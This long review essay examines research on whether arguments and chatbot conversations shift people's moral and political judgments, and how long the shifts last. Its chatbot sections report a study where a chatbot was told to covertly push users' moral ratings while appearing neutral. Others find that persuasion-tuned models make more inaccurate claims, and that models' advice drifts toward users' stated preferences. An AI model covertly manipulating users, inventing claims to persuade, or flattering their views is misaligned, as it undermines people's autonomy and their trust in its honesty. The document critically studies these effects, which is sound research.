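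Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but were no more likely to change their views. Oktar and colleagues conclude that arguments changed views mainly by giving students reasons to doubt their intuitions. If they are right, teaching students about the biases of intuition should add to the effect. The researchers had half the philosophy students discuss these biases every week, and it made almost no difference, although the test may have been too small. The explanation also remains tentative because the students chose the course themselves and reported their own use of intuition.

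### A contest for the best argument

Giving away money is harder than ordering pasta instead of a burger. In earlier experiments in Schwitzgebel's laboratory, moving stories had increased donations but abstract philosophical arguments had not. In 2019, he and Cushman offered a prize for a written argument that would persuade research participants to give to charity. Participants read an entry and then decided how much of a $10 bonus they would donate if they received it.

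Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer won with an argument about trachoma, an eye infection that can blind children in poor countries. They asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, and suggested that most would pay at least a thousand times the $25 it costs to prevent blindness in a poor country. They argued that the suffering of a child there surely matters more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. People who read this gave $3.98 on average, while those who read an unrelated text gave $2.58.

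The contest showed that a short argument can increase giving by about half, though the true effect may be smaller, because the top entry in a large field usually wins partly by luck. The winning argument also invites readers to imagine their own child going blind, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from that and how much from the comparison of costs.

### Defending an answer you never gave

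Outside experiments, we usually find out what persuaded someone by asking them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to show how misleading the answer can be. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements of general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

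Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that email surveillance ought to be forbidden would turn back to find a page showing that she had agreed it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two that the slip had reversed.

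Participants noticed only about 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned only afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when they had given a 1 or a 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

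The researchers also asked three people to read transcripts of the explanations and guess how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement, without knowing the original rating. Their guesses correlated with the answers being defended at .71 when those answers were false and at .59 when they were genuine. The quality of a person's argument did not show whether she had held the view a few minutes earlier.

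Hall and colleagues argue against the idea that these people had no real opinions, because it would mean that about half the population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also point out a difficulty for the theory that moral judgments come from gut feelings and reasons follow later. If people had a strong feeling about each issue, the reversed answer should have felt wrong.

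*Depolarizing American voters*, which applied the method to US politics, suggests another explanation, which is that people see a form they have filled in and infer that it must record their real attitudes. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers in its first experiment, which used a paper trick, and 41% in its second, where an error was easier to believe.

The false answers can also have a lasting effect on people's opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, showed people altered versions of their answers to political questions. Some participants only had to acknowledge each answer, while others had to explain it. About half accepted the altered answers as their own. Their opinions moved toward those answers and were still closer to them a week later. The change was larger among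 people who had given explanations. Strandberg, Hall and Johansson (2014), in *Inducing Political Attitude Change and Shifted Voting Intentions During a General Election*, report that the method can also change how people intend to vote.

So the reasons people give for a view after the fact may not explain why they first held it, but they still influence what those people think next. This complicates Horvath's proposal that philosophers should always argue for their verdicts on cases. If the order of the cases had led Ruth to the opposite verdict on Switch, she might have defended it just as fluently, and defending it might have made her more committed to it.

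### Small shifts and stubborn people

The finding that reasons rarely change minds is compatible with the success of the ethics classes. In the first meat study, the opinions of the two groups differed by 14 percentage points. By the same arithmetic as for order effects, the class must have changed the answers of at least 14 students in 100, but it could have left the other 86 unchanged. Stanley and colleagues found that most people did not reverse their decisions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared whole groups, where a minority of changed answers can produce a clear difference.

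A gap between 29% and 43% corresponds to a d of about 0.34. This is close to the effect of opposing arguments on Switch, and a little over half the effect of case order on ratings of Switch in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ. Still, an article and an hour of discussion seem to have moved opinion less than reversing the order of two short stories, which is uncomfortable, although the effects of the class were still detectable weeks later.

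The surgeon's case, where people's own verdict conflicted with a principle they had just thought obvious, had the largest effect of any argument here. Choice blindness also changes judgments through reasons people produce themselves. Self-persuasion may therefore be more effective than hearing someone else's reasons, but it also works when the starting point is false, so its success is weak evidence that people are reasoning well.

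There is little evidence that people follow the better argument. Only the experiments on incest directly compared strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, and the best of them found a very small advantage for the strong one. In the semester-long course, students read good arguments on both sides, and they went from agreeing about eating meat and luxury spending to disagreeing. They may have followed different arguments, or some may have moved toward a better view while others had not yet done so.

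To test this properly, researchers would need many arguments on the same question, rated for quality by people who disagree about the conclusion. They could then see whether the higher-rated arguments persuade more people, and whether those people still find them convincing a month later. The contest entries would be a good place to start because they all argue for the same conclusion in very different ways.

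## Do conversations with language models change moral judgments?

A chatbot can reply to the reasons a person gives for her view, unlike the article and video that everyone in an ethics class gets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Many people now ask chatbots for advice, including about what they ought to do.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early experiment, found that people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas moved toward ChatGPT's advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. The advice was inconsistent, so it could hardly have led everyone toward the right answer. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced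 them about as much as an expert's. The advice didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to influence.

Krügel and colleagues showed people a fixed piece of text. A conversation might do more, because the chatbot can respond to objections.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and analyzed the answers of 53, excluding one with incomplete data. Participants read eight descriptions of everyday wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"), and how much punishment it deserved. After each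 pair of ratings, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same act again.

In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating. The researchers told it to make her more lenient if her rating was above 5, for example by mentioning the pressure the wrongdoer was under, and stricter if her rating was below 5, for example by mentioning foreseeable harm. For ratings of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. They also told it to appear neutral, rely on questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing. The other four conversations were a control, in which a second chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

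Two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts once more. These were the average ratings of immorality:

| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The first row has fewer people because 21 of the 47 had rated every act they discussed at 5 or higher. Ratings in both groups moved in the chatbot's direction, and Teng and colleagues detected no decay in this shift over the two weeks.

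The conversations had much less effect on how much punishment people wanted. Arguing for leniency had no detectable effect. Arguing for strictness raised the average from 3.2 to 4.3, but the increase was significant only at the follow-up. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate judgment. Still, if Ruth had really come to see the manager's favoritism as much worse, one might expect her to want a somewhat harsher penalty. Perhaps some people only changed how they used the scale.

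Teng and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as a change in core moral values. They chose acts that an earlier group had rated as moderately immoral, so that ratings could move in either direction. That group's average confidence in its ratings ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale, depending on the act. Considered judgments require confidence, and most of these people seem to have been only moderately confident. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift opinions about a teammate who passes the ball only to his friends, but not that it can shift someone's views on cruelty.

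### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A bigger problem is how the researchers decided which way the chatbot would push each rating. Suppose Ruth would usually rate the manager's favoritism 6, but today she gives it an 8. Next time she will probably give a lower rating, even if nobody talks to her about it. When ratings are picked for being high, some are high by chance, so the average tends to fall when people answer again. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it moves ratings in the same directions that the chatbot was pushing them.

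The control ratings in the table can't show how large this effect was, because they combine high and low ratings. Their average was near the middle of the scale, where falls and rises mostly cancel out.

The earlier research on stability allows a rough estimate of how much regression to the mean to expect. When people judged sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, their answers had a correlation of .66. With that correlation, extreme ratings should move about a third of the way back toward the overall average. Initial ratings in Hong Kong averaged about 6, so without any persuasion, ratings that started at 7.5 would fall by about 0.5 points and ratings that started at 3.2 would rise by about 1 point. The actual changes after two weeks were 0.7 and 1.5 points. The correlation comes from different people and different cases, but the estimate suggests that regression could explain much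 of the change that remained at the follow-up.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into those above 5 and those below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, but the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. People can remember an answer they gave five minutes ago, so their ratings are unlikely to regress much in that time. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, although the check on stricter judgments involved only about two dozen people.

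The check on the follow-up is less convincing. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers took this as evidence that persuasion had lasted. But it also means that the control ratings, which nobody had argued about, were moving closer to those the chatbot had lowered. To show that persuasion lasted, the researchers needed to test whether the total change from the first rating to the last was larger after persuasion than in control ratings that started equally high. Their check doesn't include that comparison.

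They also calculated a single persuasion score for each condition, which was higher for the persuasive chatbot both immediately and after two weeks. This score has the same weakness. After a persuasive conversation, a fall from 8 to 7 and a rise from 2 to 3 both counted as successes. In the control condition, the fall counted as negative and the rise as positive, so regression would raise the persuasive chatbot's score more than the control's.

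Choosing the direction by coin toss would solve most of this. Some people who started at 8 would then hear arguments for an even stricter judgment, and regression would affect them as much as it affected those who heard arguments for leniency. Having a chatbot discuss the act without taking a side would also help, because five minutes of thinking about an act might make anyone's opinion of it less extreme.

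The published effect sizes need correcting too. For stricter judgments at the follow-up, the abstract gives a Cohen's d of 2.069 and the main text gives 2.269. Both would be extremely large, and neither fits the averages. The main text's figure is probably the standard deviation of people's individual changes, printed by mistake as the effect size. If so, the average change of 1.48 points among 26 people gives a test statistic of 1.48 ÷ (2.269 ÷ √26), or 3.33. After correction for three comparisons, the p-value is .008, as the paper reports. The other effect sizes for changes in ratings fit the same explanation.

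Dividing the average changes by the spread of the ratings gives a d of about 0.95 for stricter judgments, both right after the conversation and two weeks later. For more lenient judgments, d is about 0.6 right after the conversation and 0.7 two weeks later. These effects are still large, but they undermine the researchers' claim that the influence grew over the two weeks. That claim relies on the published effect sizes, which rose mainly because people's changes had become more varied.

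### Advice without reasons

Even if the immediate effect is real, the chatbot's reasons may have persuaded people, or people may have just gone along with the chatbot. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these explanations using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and obligation. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover that you could get $300 for it online.

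In their first experiment, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas before saying what should be done. Some read advice for the selfish option and others read advice for the altruistic one. The advice moved the two groups' average answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from someone with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the chatbot, but the advice was no more persuasive when attributed to the philosopher.

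The second experiment tested whether a chatbot's track record affects how much people follow its moral advice. Each of 490 people judged one dilemma, then asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance sessions to a participant whose teammates weren't pulling their weight. Participants rated this version far lower, but when it then gave sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma, they followed it as much as the others followed the useful version. Among people who had used the useful version, selfish and altruistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart. The effect would probably be smaller on a typical dilemma, because the researchers had picked two on which advice had already worked in the first experiment.

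It can be sensible to defer to an adviser whose judgment has proved better than one's own. If people were deferring for that reason, they should have given less weight to advice from a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance to someone with lazy colleagues.

In the third experiment, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option. One group read the advice with plausible reasons. Another read only the recommendation, with a neutral restatement of the dilemma added to match the length. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding plausible reasons did not make it detectably more effective. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

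Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough. They cite a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which adding a short justification to advice on a sacrificial dilemma did not make the advice more persuasive. This fits the finding that strong arguments about incest were barely more persuasive than weak ones. People seem to reject advice when the reasons are ridiculous, but otherwise give little weight to how good the reasons are.

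There are two reasons for caution. The group averages imply that plausible reasons moved people by about 10 points and the bare recommendation by 7, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The bare recommendation also wasn't entirely free of reasons, because the restated dilemma mentioned both prices, and the extra $100 is the main reason to sell the laptop online. Some people may have thought about the money again and changed their minds without deferring to anyone.

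Landes and colleagues worry that deference could stop people from developing their own moral understanding. Deference would also weaken reflective equilibrium. If an argument convinces Ruth to sell the laptop online, she can ask whether it would also justify breaking other promises, and reject the argument if she dislikes the answer. She can't test a recommendation this way if it comes without an argument.

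### Kidney markets and transgender rights

Few studies have tested whether chatbots' effects on moral opinions last more than two weeks. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had a chatbot argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. He chose the topic partly because economists favor the idea much more than the public does, so persuading people would at least move them toward expert opinion. The study began with 632 Americans, who rated their support from 1 to 9. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view, while everyone else exchanged a few messages with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4o.

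The chatbot used one of four styles of argument. It appealed to the good of society, to individual rights, or to emotion, or it told a story, such as one about a young woman with kidney failure in a remote village. Right after the conversation, support had risen by about 0.6 points on average, and no style was clearly more effective than another.

Sheen asked the same question after one, seven and eighteen weeks. At eighteen weeks, when 350 people remained in the study, those who had talked to the chatbot averaged 4.27, a statistically significant increase from 3.95 before the conversation. The control group had barely changed. But the difference between the two groups' changes was significant only right after the conversation (d = 0.42) and a week later (d = 0.26). At seven and eighteen weeks, d was below 0.2. The result is compatible with either a small lasting effect or none.

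The thesis also reports that only stories still had an effect after seven weeks. That conclusion relies too much on the threshold for statistical significance, because the effects were similar in size, with a d of 0.22 for stories, 0.19 for arguments about the good of society, and 0.18 for emotional appeals.

In a second study, 867 people discussed either kidney markets or free trade with a newer model. Sheen expected opinions on free trade to be harder to change because people would have thought about it more, but he found no difference between the topics. He followed these participants for only a week, and by then the difference from the control group was no longer significant.

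Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, studied conversations about transgender rights, a topic on which many people already have strong opinions. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss the topic with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. They modeled the chatbot's approach on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers have long, nonjudgmental conversations with voters on their doorsteps. Participants first filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the chatbot was supposed to appeal to the values they cared about most, but it mostly talked about fairness regardless of their priorities.

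The conversations lasted about six exchanges. Afterwards, people felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. They also said they were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition, and agreed slightly more that, for example, transgender people deserve the same rights as other Americans.

A week later, most of this had faded. In the analysis with the most adjustments, the gain in warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the gain in willingness to act fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04. Neither remaining effect was distinguishable from zero. Agreement with the statements about rights, the measure closest to a moral judgment, had initially risen by only 0.09 standard deviations, but the gain was the same size a week later. It was no longer statistically significant because fewer than half of the participants came back. So the conversation may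 have changed some people's opinions a little for at least a week.

The immediate effects may be slightly overestimated, because 12% of people assigned to the chatbot dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. People who disliked being lectured about transgender rights were probably more likely to leave. The immediate effects remained when Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for differences in background and initial attitudes, but only the increase in willingness to act remained under worst-case assumptions about who had left.

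### Did people notice the influence?

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarizes four experiments with over 2,600 people. Participants trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, especially when the artificial adviser reasoned in utilitarian terms. This distrust doesn't seem to keep the advice from influencing them. Landes and colleagues found that identical advice was equally persuasive whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI, and Krügel and colleagues found that people underestimated how much ChatGPT had influenced them.

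The third experiment by Landes and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice. Their agreement did not differ detectably between the three groups, although plausible and absurd reasons had moved people's answers in opposite directions.

Teng and colleagues concluded that their participants were unaware of the persuasion, but their evidence for this is weak. They asked participants only how likable and convincing each chatbot was, and the persuasive and neutral chatbots got similar ratings. Someone can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to change her mind. A better test would have been to ask participants at the end what they thought each chatbot was trying to do.

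People can be persuaded even when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. Sheen told participants that they were about to read an argument, and the chatbot then openly argued for kidney markets. A week after the second study, he asked participants to write down an argument they had heard. Their accuracy was unrelated to how much their opinions had changed, though people who reported more vivid memories of the conversation had changed their opinions slightly more. A changed opinion can therefore outlast the memory of the argument, which makes it harder for someone to check later whether she had a good reason to change her mind.

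The little evidence on warnings isn't encouraging. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. Krügel and colleagues similarly concluded that telling people they are dealing with a chatbot is not enough. They proposed training people to use such tools more critically, but did not report a test of that training.

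### The models' own judgments

If people tend to defer to a chatbot's advice, it matters whether that advice is stable. Some tendencies seem consistent. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a study in which language models favored inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the questions were logically identical. Other tendencies change between releases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two of the best-known dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A bias in a popular chatbot pushes everyone who uses it in the same direction, whereas the biases of a person's friends may partly cancel out.

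In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral advice depends on things that should make no difference. They took 200 dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against, and simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked what to do. They varied the order of the two considerations and whether the user mentioned both at once or in separate messages. In some conversations the user also said which option she preferred, talked about the weather, or added a relevant new fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, scored how strongly each answer recommended the action.

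The four models were two versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Talk about the weather had no effect on their advice, and relevant new facts usually changed it in the right direction. But reversing the order of the considerations switched the recommendation to the other side in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations across two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%. When the user stated a preference, the average advice from GPT and the two Gemini models moved toward it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's advice did not move significantly, but Claude responded less than the other models to relevant new facts.

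Some of the reversals may be random fluctuation, as they are in people. Tennant and colleagues used settings that keep a model's answers nearly constant, but did not repeat identical conversations to measure the remaining variation. But random variation can't explain the overall pattern. Advice from all four models leaned toward whichever consideration came last when the two came in separate messages, while order had no significant effect on the average when both came in the same message.

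This could be partly reasonable, because the order in which someone raises considerations may be evidence of what she cares about. If she asks a friend for advice, hears the answer, and then says "but I did promise my uncle", the friend may infer that the promise matters to her. However, the researchers scripted the order, and someone may mention a consideration second just because she thought of it second.

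Longer conversations can produce larger changes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5's choice changed in 40.6% of cases when the researchers asked what it would do rather than what it thought.

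These figures come from questions on which a change was relatively likely, not from ordinary moral questions. Half were dilemmas based on principles from a book on justice, and models from different companies tend to disagree about such dilemmas. The rest were potentially unsafe requests, picked because one model had accepted them and another had refused. A change after ten rounds of argument isn't necessarily a fault, since we would want a person to respond to good arguments too.

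Changes are harder to justify when nobody is trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues also gave models long political texts to read, without telling them to agree. Grok 4's answers to political questions changed in 27.2% of cases, and GPT-5's in 13.5%. When the models instead searched the web and wrote a report on a political topic, their answers changed in at most about 11% of cases.

These shifts come from the text that builds up during a session, so a new conversation should start from the model's original position, unless the chatbot has stored memories of earlier ones. Ruth can therefore open a new conversation, give her reasons in the opposite order, and see whether the advice changes. She can't test her own judgment this way because she has already read Switch.

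## How much do language models change political views, and for how long?

Most of the experiments on chatbots and moral judgments were small, and few followed people for more than two weeks. Studies of political persuasion are much larger, and one followed people for up to ten months, but they are harder to interpret because political views depend on facts as well as values. A chatbot might persuade someone to support a housing policy just by telling them how many homes it would provide.

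*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued for 707 political positions. The experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, so the paper counts 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. Across all the versions tested, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

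Conversation moved people more than a fixed text did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with a smaller study of immigration and schools by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which did not find the same advantage for conversation.

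### More claims, lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more persuasive, including varying their instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen first and argue later, worked less well than the instruction only to be persuasive.

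Another method was to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for openly available models, but only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8 for the leading commercial ones. At best, training for persuasion made a model 51% more persuasive. Personal information about the participant added about 0.4 points, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6.

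The most persuasive methods also led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

The extra claims were often wrong. Fact-checking software, which agreed well with two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when GPT-4o was told to provide facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and in one of the experiments GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56%. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate,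 whereas the average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign in any of their experiments that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true. Landes and colleagues found that people reject absurd reasons for moral advice, but an invented statistic about hospital waiting times doesn't look absurd.

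Accuracy and persuasiveness don't always conflict. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 percentage points, with no detectable change in persuasiveness.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower model

A shift of 9 points is easier to interpret if we know what a skilled person could achieve in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies.

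| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, because every group except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

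The debaters then spent another eight hours being coached with a tool built around the models that had beaten them. They could talk to a model, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The models' lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 in the analysis designed to measure the effect of coaching. The table's 4.6 for uncoached debaters is therefore not directly comparable with the 4.1 below it.

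Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these switches may be random fluctuation, but that can't explain the gap between models and humans, which averaged 16.5 points. By the same arithmetic as for order effects, the side that at least 16 of every 100 opponents ended up on would have depended on whether they talked to a model or a human.

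The models lost their advantage when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people. They normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues limited a group of models to about 55 words per message and made them wait 92 seconds. The measured difference in persuasiveness between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7.

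The researchers think the faster models won because they could make more factual claims. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness well across humans and models, and the limits cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. But this can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made only four or five even with coaching, yet they tied with models that made 12. In an analysis that included the slower models, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better.

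As in the 2025 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

The last experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

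### After a month, and after ten

These effects were measured minutes after a conversation, and they mostly fade. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after their 2025 conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the first conversation's effect and 42% of the second's remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 American presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that these conversations moved more than 2,300 participants by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

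Lin and colleagues got that third by using each person's change right after the conversation to predict how far she would be from her starting point at the follow-up, not by comparing the two groups again. The coefficient was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points at first was typically 3.4 points from where she started. The coefficient fell to 0.25 when they assumed that the 16% who didn't return had gone back to their original views.

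This method can show a lasting change even when nobody was persuaded. Suppose Ruth's real preference for a candidate is 60, but she carelessly enters 50 before the conversation, then 60 after it and 60 again a month later. She would count as someone whose change had lasted completely, although the chatbot had not changed her preference. If everyone's ratings were a fixed opinion plus small random errors, the best guess at the third rating would be roughly the average of the first two, and the coefficient would be close to 0.5 without any persuasion. The simulations Lin and colleagues ran to support their method did not include such errors in the first two ratings.

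Comparing the Harris and Trump groups directly avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues also did this, and the remaining difference was 26% of the original, too small to distinguish from zero. They point out that this comparison detects small effects less well. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but there was no difference in intended votes for Trump. So some of the effect may have lasted a month, but the evidence is weaker than "a third" suggests.

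The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to models and expert persuaders. In the three experiments on British policies, 2,782 people rated the policies again after a median of ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. With the margin of error, the models' remaining effect could be between 0.4 and 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original.

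The table includes the studies of chatbots and moral judgments, along with *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy.

| Study | Topic | Delay | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth toward transgender people | 1 week | 44%, not distinguishable from zero |
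| Crabtree and colleagues | Willingness to act for transgender rights | 1 week | 17%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Agreement with statements about transgender rights | 1 week | About 100% of a very small effect, not distinguishable from zero |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | A faint effect (d = 0.15) |
| Sheen, first study | Kidney markets | 1 week | 62% |
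| Sheen, first study | Kidney markets | 7 and 18 weeks | Under half, not distinguishable from zero |
| Teng and colleagues | Everyday wrongdoing | 2 weeks | No detectable decay, but regression to the mean may explain much of this |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British policies | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | 34% from individual changes; 26% from comparing groups, not distinguishable from zero |
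| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | British policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |

Much of the variation comes from the delay before follow-up. The two studies of British policies are the easiest to compare, and together they suggest that decay slows down. After ten months, 14% of the effect remained. If only about 39% had carried over from each month to the next, less than a hundredth of 1% would have remained. A conversation may produce a large change that mostly disappears within weeks and a small one that lasts much longer. The models and policies differed between the studies, so this is only a rough picture.

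Shares are also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. Agreement with the statements about transgender rights rose so little that a tiny difference in the follow-up answers could have changed the share from 100% to 50% or 150%. The share also depends on the method, and Lin and colleagues got two different figures from the same people. A high share can also reflect a change that would have happened without the chatbot, as it probably does in the Hong Kong study by Teng and colleagues.

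The topic probably also affects how long a change lasts. According to the study of Democrats, people build up their feelings about the other party over years, and the media presumably reinforce them daily. Few people hear about a particular housing policy every day, so nothing pushes them back. It may also matter who produces the arguments. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports early signs that people who come up with arguments against their own side change less at first but keep more of the change. This fits the finding that people's own verdict on the surgeon's case still affected their principles hours later, but the follow-up sample was small.

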